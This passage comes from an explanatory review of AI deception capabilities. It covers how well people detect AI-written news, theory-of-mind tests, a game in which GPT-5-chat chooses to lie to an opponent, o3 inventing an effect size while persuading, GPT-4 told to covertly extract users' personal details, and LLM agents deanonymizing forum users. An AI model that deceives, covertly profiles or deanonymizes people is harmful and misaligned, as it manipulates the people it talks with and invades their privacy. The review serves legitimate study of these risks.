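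Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude in *Can Humans Tell?* that people cannot distinguish AI-written news from human-written news. Their 1,054 participants rated news passages on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and the average ratings for six models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, were all near the midpoint. However, about 98% of the passages were AI-written, so the comparison with human writing depends on very few examples. The result for the small models is more informative, since it suggests that writing a passable news item has not required a leading system for some time.

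Recognising that AI wrote a text would not show whether it was true, since people also use AI to write accurate text. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that more suspicious participants were no better at detection. It also found that people's ability to spot fake news fell by 10.2 percentage points over a long series of items. Someone who can easily produce many false articles might therefore benefit from the volume alone, because tired readers miss more of them. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which warning people that an AI might have written a text did not help them detect it, but made them trust everything less.

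### What a reader can check

The following paragraph mixes fact and invention on a harmless subject:

> Growers around Wakefield, in Yorkshire, raise rhubarb in dark sheds and pick it by candlelight. The stalks grow so fast that visitors can hear them creak. The use of candles dates from 1911, when a grower named Edith Lumb noticed that stalks picked by lamplight went limp two days sooner. Her neighbours laughed, but within three winters most of them had switched to candles.

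| Claim | Status | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Growers use dark sheds and candles | True | A quick search confirms it |
| Visitors can hear the stalks creak | True | Recordings are available online |
| Edith Lumb introduced the candles in 1911 | Invented | Census records might show whether someone of that name lived there, but not what she noticed |
| Lamplight made stalks go limp two days sooner | Invented | A grower could test it, but few readers could |
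| The neighbours laughed, then changed their minds | Invented | Almost nothing could confirm or refute it |

Readers will probably doubt the creaking most, but it is true, and anyone who looks it up may trust the rest of the paragraph more. The invented name, year and "two days" make the story look well researched. The falsehood would be easier to detect if the discoverer were Charles Darwin, because a reader could search his published letters and find no mention of the discovery.

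Models that invent things unintentionally also do so where the errors are easy to check. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and received three different titles, with three different years, all wrong. A reader could have caught each error with a library catalogue, and a model that searched the web would probably have found the right answer. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered two or three in each of ten attempts, though anyone can see that there is only one.

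Asking a model the same question again can expose an invented claim that nobody can look up. DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai's birthday as 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew. A remembered fact tends to stay the same between attempts, while a guess often changes. If a model had made up Edith Lumb unprompted, it would probably credit someone else in a new conversation. This check is less useful against a planned deception, because the deceiver can write Lumb's name into the model's instructions and get the same story every time, though keeping a long series of lies consistent is harder.

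Careless use of AI can also leave traces in the text. A few of DC Weekly's articles ended with the model's notes about its instructions, such as a note that the article took a critical tone towards US support for the war. Another included a statement that GPT-3 had generated it. These slips helped Wack and colleagues work out when the site started using AI, but an operator who proofread the articles would have removed them. Subtler habits of style are less reliable signs. Loth and colleagues found that people who said they were familiar with fake news were somewhat better at recognising AI text (a correlation of 0.35), but they note that software trained to detect one generation of models quickly becomes less accurate on the next.

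All these checks take time, and they work only if the reader makes them before acting. Levine reports that people uncover most everyday lies afterwards, through evidence or a confession.

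## Theory of mind: predicting beliefs and acting on them

A lie has to fit what the listener already believes. The car seller could not blame the rough idling on cold weather if the buyer had heard the same noise on a hot afternoon. He needs theory of mind to keep track of her beliefs and choose a lie she will believe. Psychologists usually test this ability with short stories, which are easy to give to a language model. The best models now do very well on the simplest stories. Results are more mixed when a model has to act on someone's beliefs. One model that persuaded people well did no better than chance when it first had to find out what its target knew and wanted.

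### Beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally believes the marble is still there. Young children tend to say "the box", because they know the marble is there. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) write in *Understanding Large Language Models* that children develop a theory of mind at age four to six.

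Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief. A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief. Suppose Sally watches unnoticed through a window while Anne moves the marble. Sally knows that the marble is in the box, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket. Sally's third-order belief is that Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket, so Sally could fool Anne by pretending to search there.

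Deceivers can easily end up in Anne's position. If the car buyer has quietly had the engine inspected, she knows the tune-up story is false, but a seller who thinks she still trusts him will keep telling it.

### Human-level scores and a transparent bag

Large models began to do well on these tests in 2023. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the study's hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to Keller and Eisenmann.

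*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with people on a wider set of tasks. According to a summary in *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, people and models both got nearly all the false-belief questions right. GPT-4 recognised irony better than people did, but had trouble spotting a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. Llama 2 70B seemed good at this, though possibly only because it tended to assume that speakers were ignorant.

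In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested models of the same generation on longer chains of beliefs. GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them on the questions labelled sixth-order.

Others doubted that these scores reflected an understanding of belief. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on slightly altered versions of Kosinski's stories. In one original story, a character finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if she believed the label. Ullman concluded that whatever was inside these models was "probably not Theory-of-Mind".

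Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the altered stories one detail at a time to find out why models failed. The models often missed the ordinary inference that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Many of the errors disappeared when the story stated this explicitly, so the failures came partly from misunderstanding transparency rather than beliefs. Even so, a deceiver who mispredicts what the target believes will fail, whatever the cause of the error.

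A correct answer doesn't always show reasoning about beliefs. Someone could pass the Sally test just by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommended ruling out such learnt associations, as researchers do with animals. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) reviewed the conflicting results in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* and argued that in many tests, doing well on the task is mistaken for having the ability behind it.

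### How far newer models meet the objection

The best models can usually track simple false beliefs. For *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) wrote new stories in which objects move between bags, boxes and baskets while characters come and go. Distinctive phrases from the stories were rare or absent in about 4.6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of public training text, so models are unlikely to have memorised them. Six capable models had to say in one word what an absent character believed a container held. When the belief was false, they were right 99.7% of the time. The small model GPT-4o mini was right only 16% of the time, and when it was wrong it always named the actual contents, as a young child would.

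These stories did not include Ullman's own alterations, so an unusual detail might still make the models fail. Smaller models also remain well behind people. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 short passages to 41 models that anyone can download and run. The predictions of only 14 models clearly depended on whether the character had seen the object move. The best models reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for people. Each tenfold increase in size added about 8 points.

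Higher-order beliefs are still difficult. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question can mention many beliefs and still be easy. If four friends all watch the marble go into the box together, the answer to "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is?" is "the box". The paper therefore counts the different events someone must keep apart to answer a question. In the story with the window, Anne's own belief comes from moving the marble, but her belief about Sally's belief comes from Sally putting it in the basket earlier. That makes two events, so the question really is second-order.

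By this count, the sixth-order questions in Street et al.'s test involve only 2.0 separate events on average. In nearly half of the true statements with three or more layers of belief, the nested belief appears explicitly in the story. GPT-4's lead over adults on these questions is therefore weak evidence that it can follow a long chain of beliefs. The exact average is uncertain because You et al. used a language model to label the events.

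Their own test has 1,000 questions in which each layer of belief depends on a different event. The table's average covers GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Order of belief | GPT-6 Sol | Average of four models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.0% | 73.5% | 58.3% |
| Second | 62.0% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| Third | 58.5% | 43.6% | 58.3% |
| Fourth | 32.5% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
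| Fifth | 36.0% | 21.9% | 11.7% |

The models seem to have beaten people, but the comparison was unfair. Only 20 people took part, and they read just three of the stories. They could not reread a story while answering, whereas the models had the full text. People got only 58% of the first-order questions right, so memory probably explains much of their difficulty.

The models' scores also depend heavily on test conditions. When the models could reason in writing before answering, their average rose to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. Choosing from seven answers raised Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy from 34% to 92% across all questions about the narrative versions of the stories, but made much less difference to the other models. The low scores therefore do not show a fixed limit on what these models can work out.

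A car seller would mostly need to reason about second-order beliefs, such as whether the buyer thinks the seller is hiding something, and would rarely need fourth-order ones.

### Telling, asking or passing

Predicting a belief is useful to a deceiver only if the prediction changes what he does. Ackerman's main experiment tested whether models act on such predictions, using a game in which the model plays as A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. After a series of events in a room, the model learns which player must say what is in a certain container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before that player answers, A can tell any player what is in a container, ask any player, or pass. Telling or asking carries a half-point penalty, and passing carries none.

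| Who will answer | What has happened | Best move for A |
|---|---|---|
| B, the teammate | Someone switched the object after B left | Tell B |
| B, the teammate | B left, but still believes the truth | Pass |
| A | A saw the object go in and stayed in the room | Pass |
| A | A left while others stayed behind | Ask B |
| C, an opponent | C believes the truth | Lie to C, or pass |
| C, an opponent | C already believes something false | Pass |

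Ackerman gave 26 kinds of scenario to 28 models, ten times each, and to ten people, once each. The people came from Slack channels about AI alignment, and Ackerman suspects they were more intelligent and attentive than average. With so few people, the human results mainly show that people can do the task, so "human level" is only a rough benchmark here.

Many current models can reason in writing before they answer, but some recent ones matched people at keeping track of what others knew even without doing so. GPT-5.2-chat made the right choice 98% of the time both when it had to notice that its teammate lacked knowledge and when it had to tell a true belief from a false one. Claude Opus 4.6 did equally well on the first task but scored only 60% on the second, where always making the same move would score 50%. Models that failed the second task mostly told their teammate things the teammate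 already believed.

Ackerman reports that without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 failed every task, though his own figures show that GPT-4o scored 90% at noticing what its teammate did not know. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on every task.

The models' mistakes suggest that they were tracking characters' beliefs and not just matching familiar wording. Models that answered without reasoning became less accurate when a story had more changes in what characters knew or believed, but adding irrelevant events made little difference. This pattern would be expected if they were updating a record of each character's beliefs.

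Models were much worse at recognising when they lacked information. In one scenario, C puts an apple in a box, and the model's character leaves while the others stay. The others could then have moved the apple, so the model should ask its teammate. Without reasoning, GPT-5 chose to pass instead of asking, as if the apple were certain to still be there. With reasoning, it noted that the others might have moved the apple, and asked. Without reasoning, no model did much better than chance on these scenarios, and newer models did no better than older ones. With reasoning, several recent models reached human level.

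When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, the average score of seven capable models on this task rose from 53% to 92%. The models could choose the right move once they were told who knew what, but they had difficulty working out from the story that they might be missing something. A seller with this weakness might not think to ask the buyer whether she had learnt anything since they last spoke.

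When the models reasoned before answering, they also lied more often and were much better at lying only when it would help them. A lie loses a team half a point but can stop the other team from scoring a whole point, so it helps only if the opponent currently believes the truth. In one scenario, C, an opponent, had seen an apple go into a bag. GPT-5-chat chose to pass when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, it worked out that C would answer correctly and told C that the bag held a brick.

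The newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier ones, which Ackerman thinks may be due to training in character. They may still be just as able to lie. The rules allowed lying, and no real opponent heard the lies. The game therefore shows that these models can work out when a lie would help them, but it doesn't show whether anyone would believe the lie.

### Thinking one step ahead

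Each scenario in Ackerman's game has a single decision, but in repeated games players can also learn from each other's moves and try to outguess each other. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models in two repeated games.

One was rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents that reasoned at different levels. The following invented example shows how the levels work for a player who has often chosen rock.

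| Opponent's level | What it expects the player to do | What it plays | Player's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing in particular; it follows its own habit | Scissors, say | Rock |
| 1 | Play rock again | Paper | Scissors |
| 2 | Foresee paper, and play scissors | Rock | Paper |

The best strategy is to think exactly one level above the opponent, because thinking too far ahead can lose just as thinking too little can. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a level-2 player will play paper, which loses to a level-0 opponent who plays scissors.

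People and models played 40 rounds against each level, without knowing which level they faced. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. Its score rose by about 0.06 points a round with each step up in opponent sophistication, while people's scores fell by about 0.03. A statistical analysis of the moves suggested that GPT-5 had adjusted to all three levels, while people had clearly adjusted only to the simplest. DeepSeek's model did worse than people overall.

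In the other game, an employee chose whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while an employer chose whether to inspect. Shirking benefited the employee when the employer did not inspect. A computer played the employer and accounted for how its past choices would affect the employee's expectations. GPT-5 did about as well as people, averaging 0.533 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people averaged 0.545. The older GPT-4.1 scored only 0.371 when it simply chose a move, but 0.556 when instructed to predict the employer's choice first. It could evidently anticipate the employer, but did not do so unless prompted.

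People played under much harder conditions than the models. They had at most three seconds for each move in rock-paper-scissors and four in the inspection game, and had to remember earlier rounds. The models had no time limit and could see a written record of the last ten rounds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would have made the comparison stronger. With the record and a minute to think, people might well have closed the gap in rock-paper-scissors, and they had already tied in the inspection game. The results show that GPT-5 can anticipate an opponent at least as well as people who have to decide quickly. People have only a few seconds to respond in spoken conversation, but they can take longer when typing.

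The opponents were also computer programs that followed fixed rules. A system good at finding patterns could beat them without representing beliefs. Predicting a person who can change strategy, or who has reason to hide what they want, could be harder.

### Finding out what someone knows and wants

A deceiver often has to find out what the target believes and cares about, then use that to decide what to say. This ability is called planning theory of mind. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames to measure it.

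A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, each affecting three things, such as energy production, marine life and jobs. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five at first. In the invented example below, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target likes all three, so each increase counts as +1 and each decrease as −1. An asterisk marks the effects that the target does not know at first.

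| Proposal | Energy | Marine life | Jobs | Total the target sees at first | Total after two disclosures | Total with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +1* | 0 | +1* | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | +1 | −1* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At first the target prefers C. If the persuader reveals that A would increase energy production, A and C tie at 1, and the target keeps its earlier choice. If the persuader also reveals that C would harm marine life, C drops to 0 and the target switches to A. But if the persuader then mentions both benefits of B, the target will choose B. To win, the persuader has to state the two true facts about A and C and leave out the two about B. The target then chooses A although B would have suited it better, so the persuader has misled it by omission.

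The right facts to reveal depend on the target's preferences. If this target disliked energy production, learning that A increases it would count against A.

In the first version of the game, the target was a bot that answered questions about its knowledge and preferences but gave no information unless asked. Only facts about the proposals could change its choice, so rhetoric had no effect. The persuader could see the bot's knowledge and preferences in half of the games and had to ask about them in the rest.

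Moore and colleagues also worked out how often someone would win by revealing facts at random. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two are harmful and five make no difference. If the persuader makes n random disclosures, possibly with repeats, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The second is the chance of mentioning both needed facts if the harmful ones don't come up. With six disclosures, these are 0.221 and 0.340, and their product is 7.5%, the highest chance for any number of disclosures. The researchers used a more generous 10% as their standard for chance.

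OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games when it could see the bot's knowledge and preferences, while people with the same information won only 22%. When both had to ask for this information, people won 29%, 11 percentage points more than the model. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with o3, a newer OpenAI model that also reasons before it answers. It won 65% of its games with the information in view but only 6% when it had to ask, which is no better than chance. The people were 124 online workers, some of whom never won a game and a few of whom won every time.

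In the games where persuaders had to ask, people asked 6.1 questions a game and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts. That is too many when some facts are harmful. A persuader who picks five different facts at random has a 10 in 126 chance, or about 8%, of including both needed facts and neither harmful one, which is close to o3's actual result.

In one conversation, o3 told the bot that proposal A would speed up AI development and increase public trust, and only then asked what it liked. The bot disliked both effects. o3 then argued that faster progress would bring regulation sooner, and later claimed that one effect was about three times as large as the others. The game had no effect sizes, so o3 made this up. A person might have found these arguments persuasive, but the bot ignored them.

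### The same model against real people

The second and third experiments in the 2026 study used people in place of the bot. In the second, 152 people took part as persuaders or targets. The researchers assigned each target a set of preferences and offered a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fitted those preferences. In the third, with 79 people, the targets acted on their own preferences, which they had given in an earlier survey. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or to o3.

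| Target | o3, when it had to ask | People, when they had to ask | o3, with the information in view | People, with the information in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against real people, o3 was no longer at a disadvantage. It did significantly better than human persuaders when it had the information, but when it had to ask for it, its lead was not statistically significant in either experiment.

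These experiments were much smaller than the first. The researchers excluded games in which the target's first choice did not match the target's preferences, which removed nearly half of the games in the second experiment and more than half in the third. Targets made that choice before the conversation, so o3 could not have influenced which games were excluded. Its advantage with the information in view also held when the researchers included those games. The exact percentages in the last row are still very uncertain, and the 94% figure comes from only 18 games.

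In the second experiment, the model won half of the games in which it had no information about the target, though it asked only 0.4 questions per game, so its success did not come from asking better questions. Moore and colleagues also calculated that the bot, after reading the same conversations, would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2% of them, whether the persuader was o3 or a human. People were therefore persuaded by things that would not have persuaded the bot.

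One reason is that people are more cooperative than the bot. Some reveal a preference without being asked, for example by asking "Which plan is best for the environment?" When two proposals seemed equally good, the bot always kept its first choice, while people could switch to the one the persuader wanted. In the second experiment, targets almost never made a worse choice than the bot would have made, and about a fifth of the time they made a better one. Much of o3's success there came from persuasion that didn't harm the target, so it is weak evidence of an ability to deceive.

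People can also change what they care about. In one conversation, o3 argued that strict safety controls often hide problems, which might make someone value those controls less. o3 also gave people more facts than human persuaders did, much as the AI that beat the debaters made more claims. The extra facts may have helped convince people, but they didn't help o3 against the bot, and some were harmful there.

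### Persuasion without planning

These results show that a model can persuade people without first working out what they know and want, so an AI's victory over debaters is no evidence that it has planning theory of mind. A high score on false-belief stories is no evidence of it either, because predicting where Sally will look does not require asking her a question or changing her mind. Conversely, a model that fails to persuade the bot may still be very persuasive with people.

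Moore and colleagues suggest that people understand beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, whereas o3 relies on learnt associations between situations and arguments. The results fit this account but do not establish it. The researchers note that o3 might also have failed because it planned poorly over several steps, lost track of what it had learnt, or was used to more cooperative partners. o3 could use the bot's preferences when it was given them, and usually chose the right facts. It mainly had trouble recognising that it needed this information before it started to argue, much as Ackerman's models had trouble recognising their own ignorance.

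That weakness may be smaller in newer models. In Ackerman's study, several models released after o3 (April 2025) asked for missing information when they could reason first. But Ackerman's game gives players an explicit option to ask, and one question is enough. MindGames requires players to ask a series of questions and withhold facts until they have the answers. The 2026 study did not test a later model on this, so it is unclear how much has changed.

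Human persuaders rarely used planning theory of mind with other people either. They had shown they could do it against the bot, but against people with assigned preferences they asked only 1.6 questions a game, down from 6.1. Careful questioning takes effort, and most conversations seem to go well enough without it. A deceiver who doesn't do it would therefore lose little if the target talks freely. When the car buyer asks about the engine and says she is worried about the cost, she tells the seller most of what he needs to know.

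It would matter more with someone guarded, such as an experienced negotiator or an investigator who asks questions but doesn't answer any. Moore and colleagues expect people to do better than o3 with listeners who think carefully about each argument, but they have not tested this. Players in hidden-role games have a reason to conceal what they know, so they are more like the bot than a cooperative buyer.

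## Knowledge about people: inferring traits and tailoring messages

A persuader who asks few questions, as o3 did, has to rely on what it already knows about people. The car seller has never met the buyer, but he knows that first-time buyers often worry about repair bills. When she mentions driving home from night shifts, he can guess that she is afraid of breaking down in the dark. He then has to use that guess to make her more likely to buy, perhaps by telling a story about how well the car starts on cold nights. Language models are good at predicting how people in general will respond and at inferring facts about one person, and they do both cheaply, but it is much less clear that this knowledge makes them more persuasive.

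### Predicting how people will respond

Language models are trained on many surveys, arguments, complaints and reports of experiments, which contain a lot of information about how people react. Researchers can test how much of this information a model can use by asking it to predict the results of experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to each experiment's materials, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, and GPT-4 was at least as accurate as human forecasters.

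The predictions therefore account for about 72% of the variation in the real effects, but they were not necessarily the right size. If three messages move opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1. A persuader could use that model to choose which message to send, but its predictions would greatly exaggerate the message's effect.

A model might also do well because its training data included the published results. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, guarded against this by using studies whose results first appeared after each model's training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts from the plans for 21 studies. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 1 point on a 100-point scale where individual answers have a standard deviation of 20. Predicting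 the average effect from the other studies gave a median error of 0.082, or about 1.6 points.

The model's advantage is clearer when errors are squared, which gives large misses more weight. After subtracting the error from the studies' own limited samples, GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 55% lower than the simple average's (0.0145 compared with 0.0323). The models also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the true result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time. No human forecasters made the same predictions, so although the models beat simple rules, the study doesn't show whether they beat economists.

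Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, built a model specifically to predict behaviour by further training the open model Llama 3.1 70B on choices people had made in psychology experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) reports that the data covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and that Centaur predicted behaviour better than the best specialised model for every task. Pirolli objects to calling Centaur a theory of human thought and considers it a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing people's choices shows that a model works as people do.

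That dispute matters more to psychologists than to a deceiver, who can use a correct prediction without knowing why it is correct. A bigger limitation is that Centaur was compared with computer models, so its success does not show that it predicts people better than other people can.

Predicting how people will respond does not require a leading model. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies that were not in its training data, its predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 13% better than GPT-4o's did.

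### Inferring facts about one person

Knowing how people respond on average is more useful to a persuader who also knows what sort of person is listening. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can infer this from ordinary writing. They spent about 112 hours recording what they could infer about the writers of 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. Nine models then guessed the same facts from the same comments. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct.

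| Fact about the writer | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

"Correct" here means that GPT-4 agreed with the researchers, since nobody asked the Reddit users. The test therefore could not have shown GPT-4 to be more accurate than the researchers. They could also search the web and see which forum each comment came from, while GPT-4 saw only the text. They needed the forum names to infer 51 of the facts, but GPT-4 got many of those right without them. However, the researchers left out about 10% of their labels because they were unsure of them, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

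The models differ from people much more in speed and cost than in accuracy. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models needed about 1/100 of the money and 1/240 of the time, which would reduce 112 hours to about 28 minutes.

One of their examples shows how an inference of this kind works. A commenter complains about an intersection on their commute where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers in the city centre turn right from the left-hand lane to keep clear of the trams. The following invented figures show how much each clue contributes:

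- Before reading the comment, suppose 1 in 100 of the forum's users lives in Melbourne. The odds are 1 to 99.
- Suppose people in Melbourne are 500 times as likely as others to mention a hook turn. The odds become 500 to 99, or about 5 to 1.
- Tourists and traffic engineers mention hook turns too, but few of them commute through one. If "my commute" is four times as likely to come from a resident as from anyone else who mentions hook turns, the odds rise to about 20 to 1, or 95%.

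The inference depends almost entirely on one piece of general knowledge, which a person from another country might have to look up. The conclusion still fits millions of people. GPT-4 was particularly good at cases like this, where the researchers had needed a search engine but little reasoning. It got 84% of them right, compared with 78% of cases that required more reasoning but no search.

Deleting the obvious clues gives limited protection because the clues are often indirect. When Staab and colleagues used commercial software to remove place names, dates, ages and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to about 55%.

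A chatbot can also draw out such clues. In 224 simulated conversations, Staab and colleagues told GPT-4 to be good company while secretly finding out the user's location, age and sex. Other copies of GPT-4 played the users, with instructions not to reveal these facts. The chatbot got 59% of the facts right, though real people might be more or less guarded than the simulated users. In MindGames, o3 often failed to ask what its target wanted, so a model may need to be told explicitly to gather information.

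More recent AI systems have identified people from anonymized profiles. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems with web access the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with direct identifiers removed. The systems correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names they gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while the researchers estimate that a human investigator could need hours. These were easy cases, because the users' original profiles were publicly linked to their real names. On a harder task, matching Reddit accounts across film forums, another of the researchers' systems found only 2.8% of the matches when 99% of its answers had to be right.

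Lermen and colleagues say that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, and that the main change is the lower cost. The lower cost matters most to someone who wants to deceive thousands of people, because a fraudster with one wealthy target could already spend a day researching that person.

Personality is harder to infer than age or location. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 interviewed people and then estimated their personality traits. Its estimates correlated with standard questionnaires at 0.443 at best. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, GPT-4 would place someone on the correct side of the average about 65% of the time (1/2 + arcsin(0.443)/π), compared with 50% by guessing. People may not do any better, since a 2015 paper cited in *On the conversational persuasiveness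 of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2025) found that computers judged personality more accurately than people did, though from Facebook likes rather than conversation.

### Debating with and without personal data

Salvi and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 is more persuasive when given personal information about the person it is debating. Between December 2023 and April 2024, 900 Americans debated either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The human opponents were ordinary online workers paid a flat fee.

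| Opponent | Odds of agreeing more with the opponent, compared with a human who had no data (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Human with data | −15.7% (−42.2% to +23.0%) |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% (−16.2% to +77.3%) |
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% (+26.0% to +160.7%) |

An 81.2% increase turns even odds into 1.812 to 1. So when GPT-4 with data and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 1.812/2.812 = 64.4% of the time, which is the paper's best-known figure.

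Only GPT-4 with personal data clearly beat the human opponents, but the experiment does not establish that the data made the difference. The original paper concluded that they did, reporting that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the data than without (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that this figure was a calculation error and that the correct P value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They estimate that the data raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. With only 150 debates per type of opponent, the experiment cannot rule out either a large benefit from tailoring or no benefit.

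The correction keeps the claim that GPT-4 used the data more effectively than people did. The data multiplied GPT-4's odds by about 1.49 and people's by 0.84, a ratio of about 1.8. However, a rough calculation from the published intervals puts that ratio between about 1.0 and 3.1, so this claim is borderline too. People also had only three or four minutes for each part of the debate, which left them little time to work out how to use the data about their opponent.

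GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with and without the data, but Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data changed which points it raised. Choosing good points would have mattered more than usual, because the instructions limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences in each part of the debate, too few to make dozens of claims. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it would explain why Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found only a small benefit from personalisation in longer conversations.

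### Why studies of tailoring disagree

Single messages have also given mixed results. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word political messages tailored to individual readers, using up to nine facts about each reader's background and politics. Compared with a control group, the tailored messages raised support by 4.8 points and a generic message raised it by 6.2. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that tailoring helped. Using more facts did not clearly help either, adding an estimated 0.13 points per fact.

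In the same study, the apparent benefit of tailoring depended heavily on what the tailored messages were compared with. Some readers received messages tailored to the wrong person. On support for NATO, correctly tailored messages had an effect of 5.6 points, wrongly tailored ones 1.0 and generic ones 8.4, and both differences from the correctly tailored messages were statistically significant. An experiment that compared only correct and wrong tailoring would therefore have found a large benefit, even though the messages GPT-4 wrote without personal data had a larger effect than either.

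Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, did find a benefit. In four studies with 1,788 people, messages that ChatGPT matched to the reader's psychological profile were more influential than non-personalised ones. The kind of data used may explain this, because age and education are only loosely related to what persuades someone, while a person who enjoys risk may respond quite differently from one who fears it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) similarly suggests that tailoring needs traits or moral values to be effective. The measures also differed, since Matz and colleagues relied partly on readers' own ratings of how persuasive a message was.

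A deceiver usually has to guess someone's personality, which reduces the benefit of tailoring a message to it. Suppose a message for extraverts becomes more persuasive in proportion to the reader's extraversion, and a message for introverts does the reverse. If the persuader chooses between them using a guess that has a correlation of r with the reader's true score, the average gain from tailoring is r times what it would be with the true score. The highest correlation from GPT-4's interviews was 0.443, which would give the persuader about 44% of the full benefit.

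Errors accumulate for simpler facts as well. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 accurate data. If it instead had to infer sex, age, education and occupation with the accuracy Staab and colleagues measured, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right only about 37% of the time (0.978 × 0.783 × 0.678 × 0.716).

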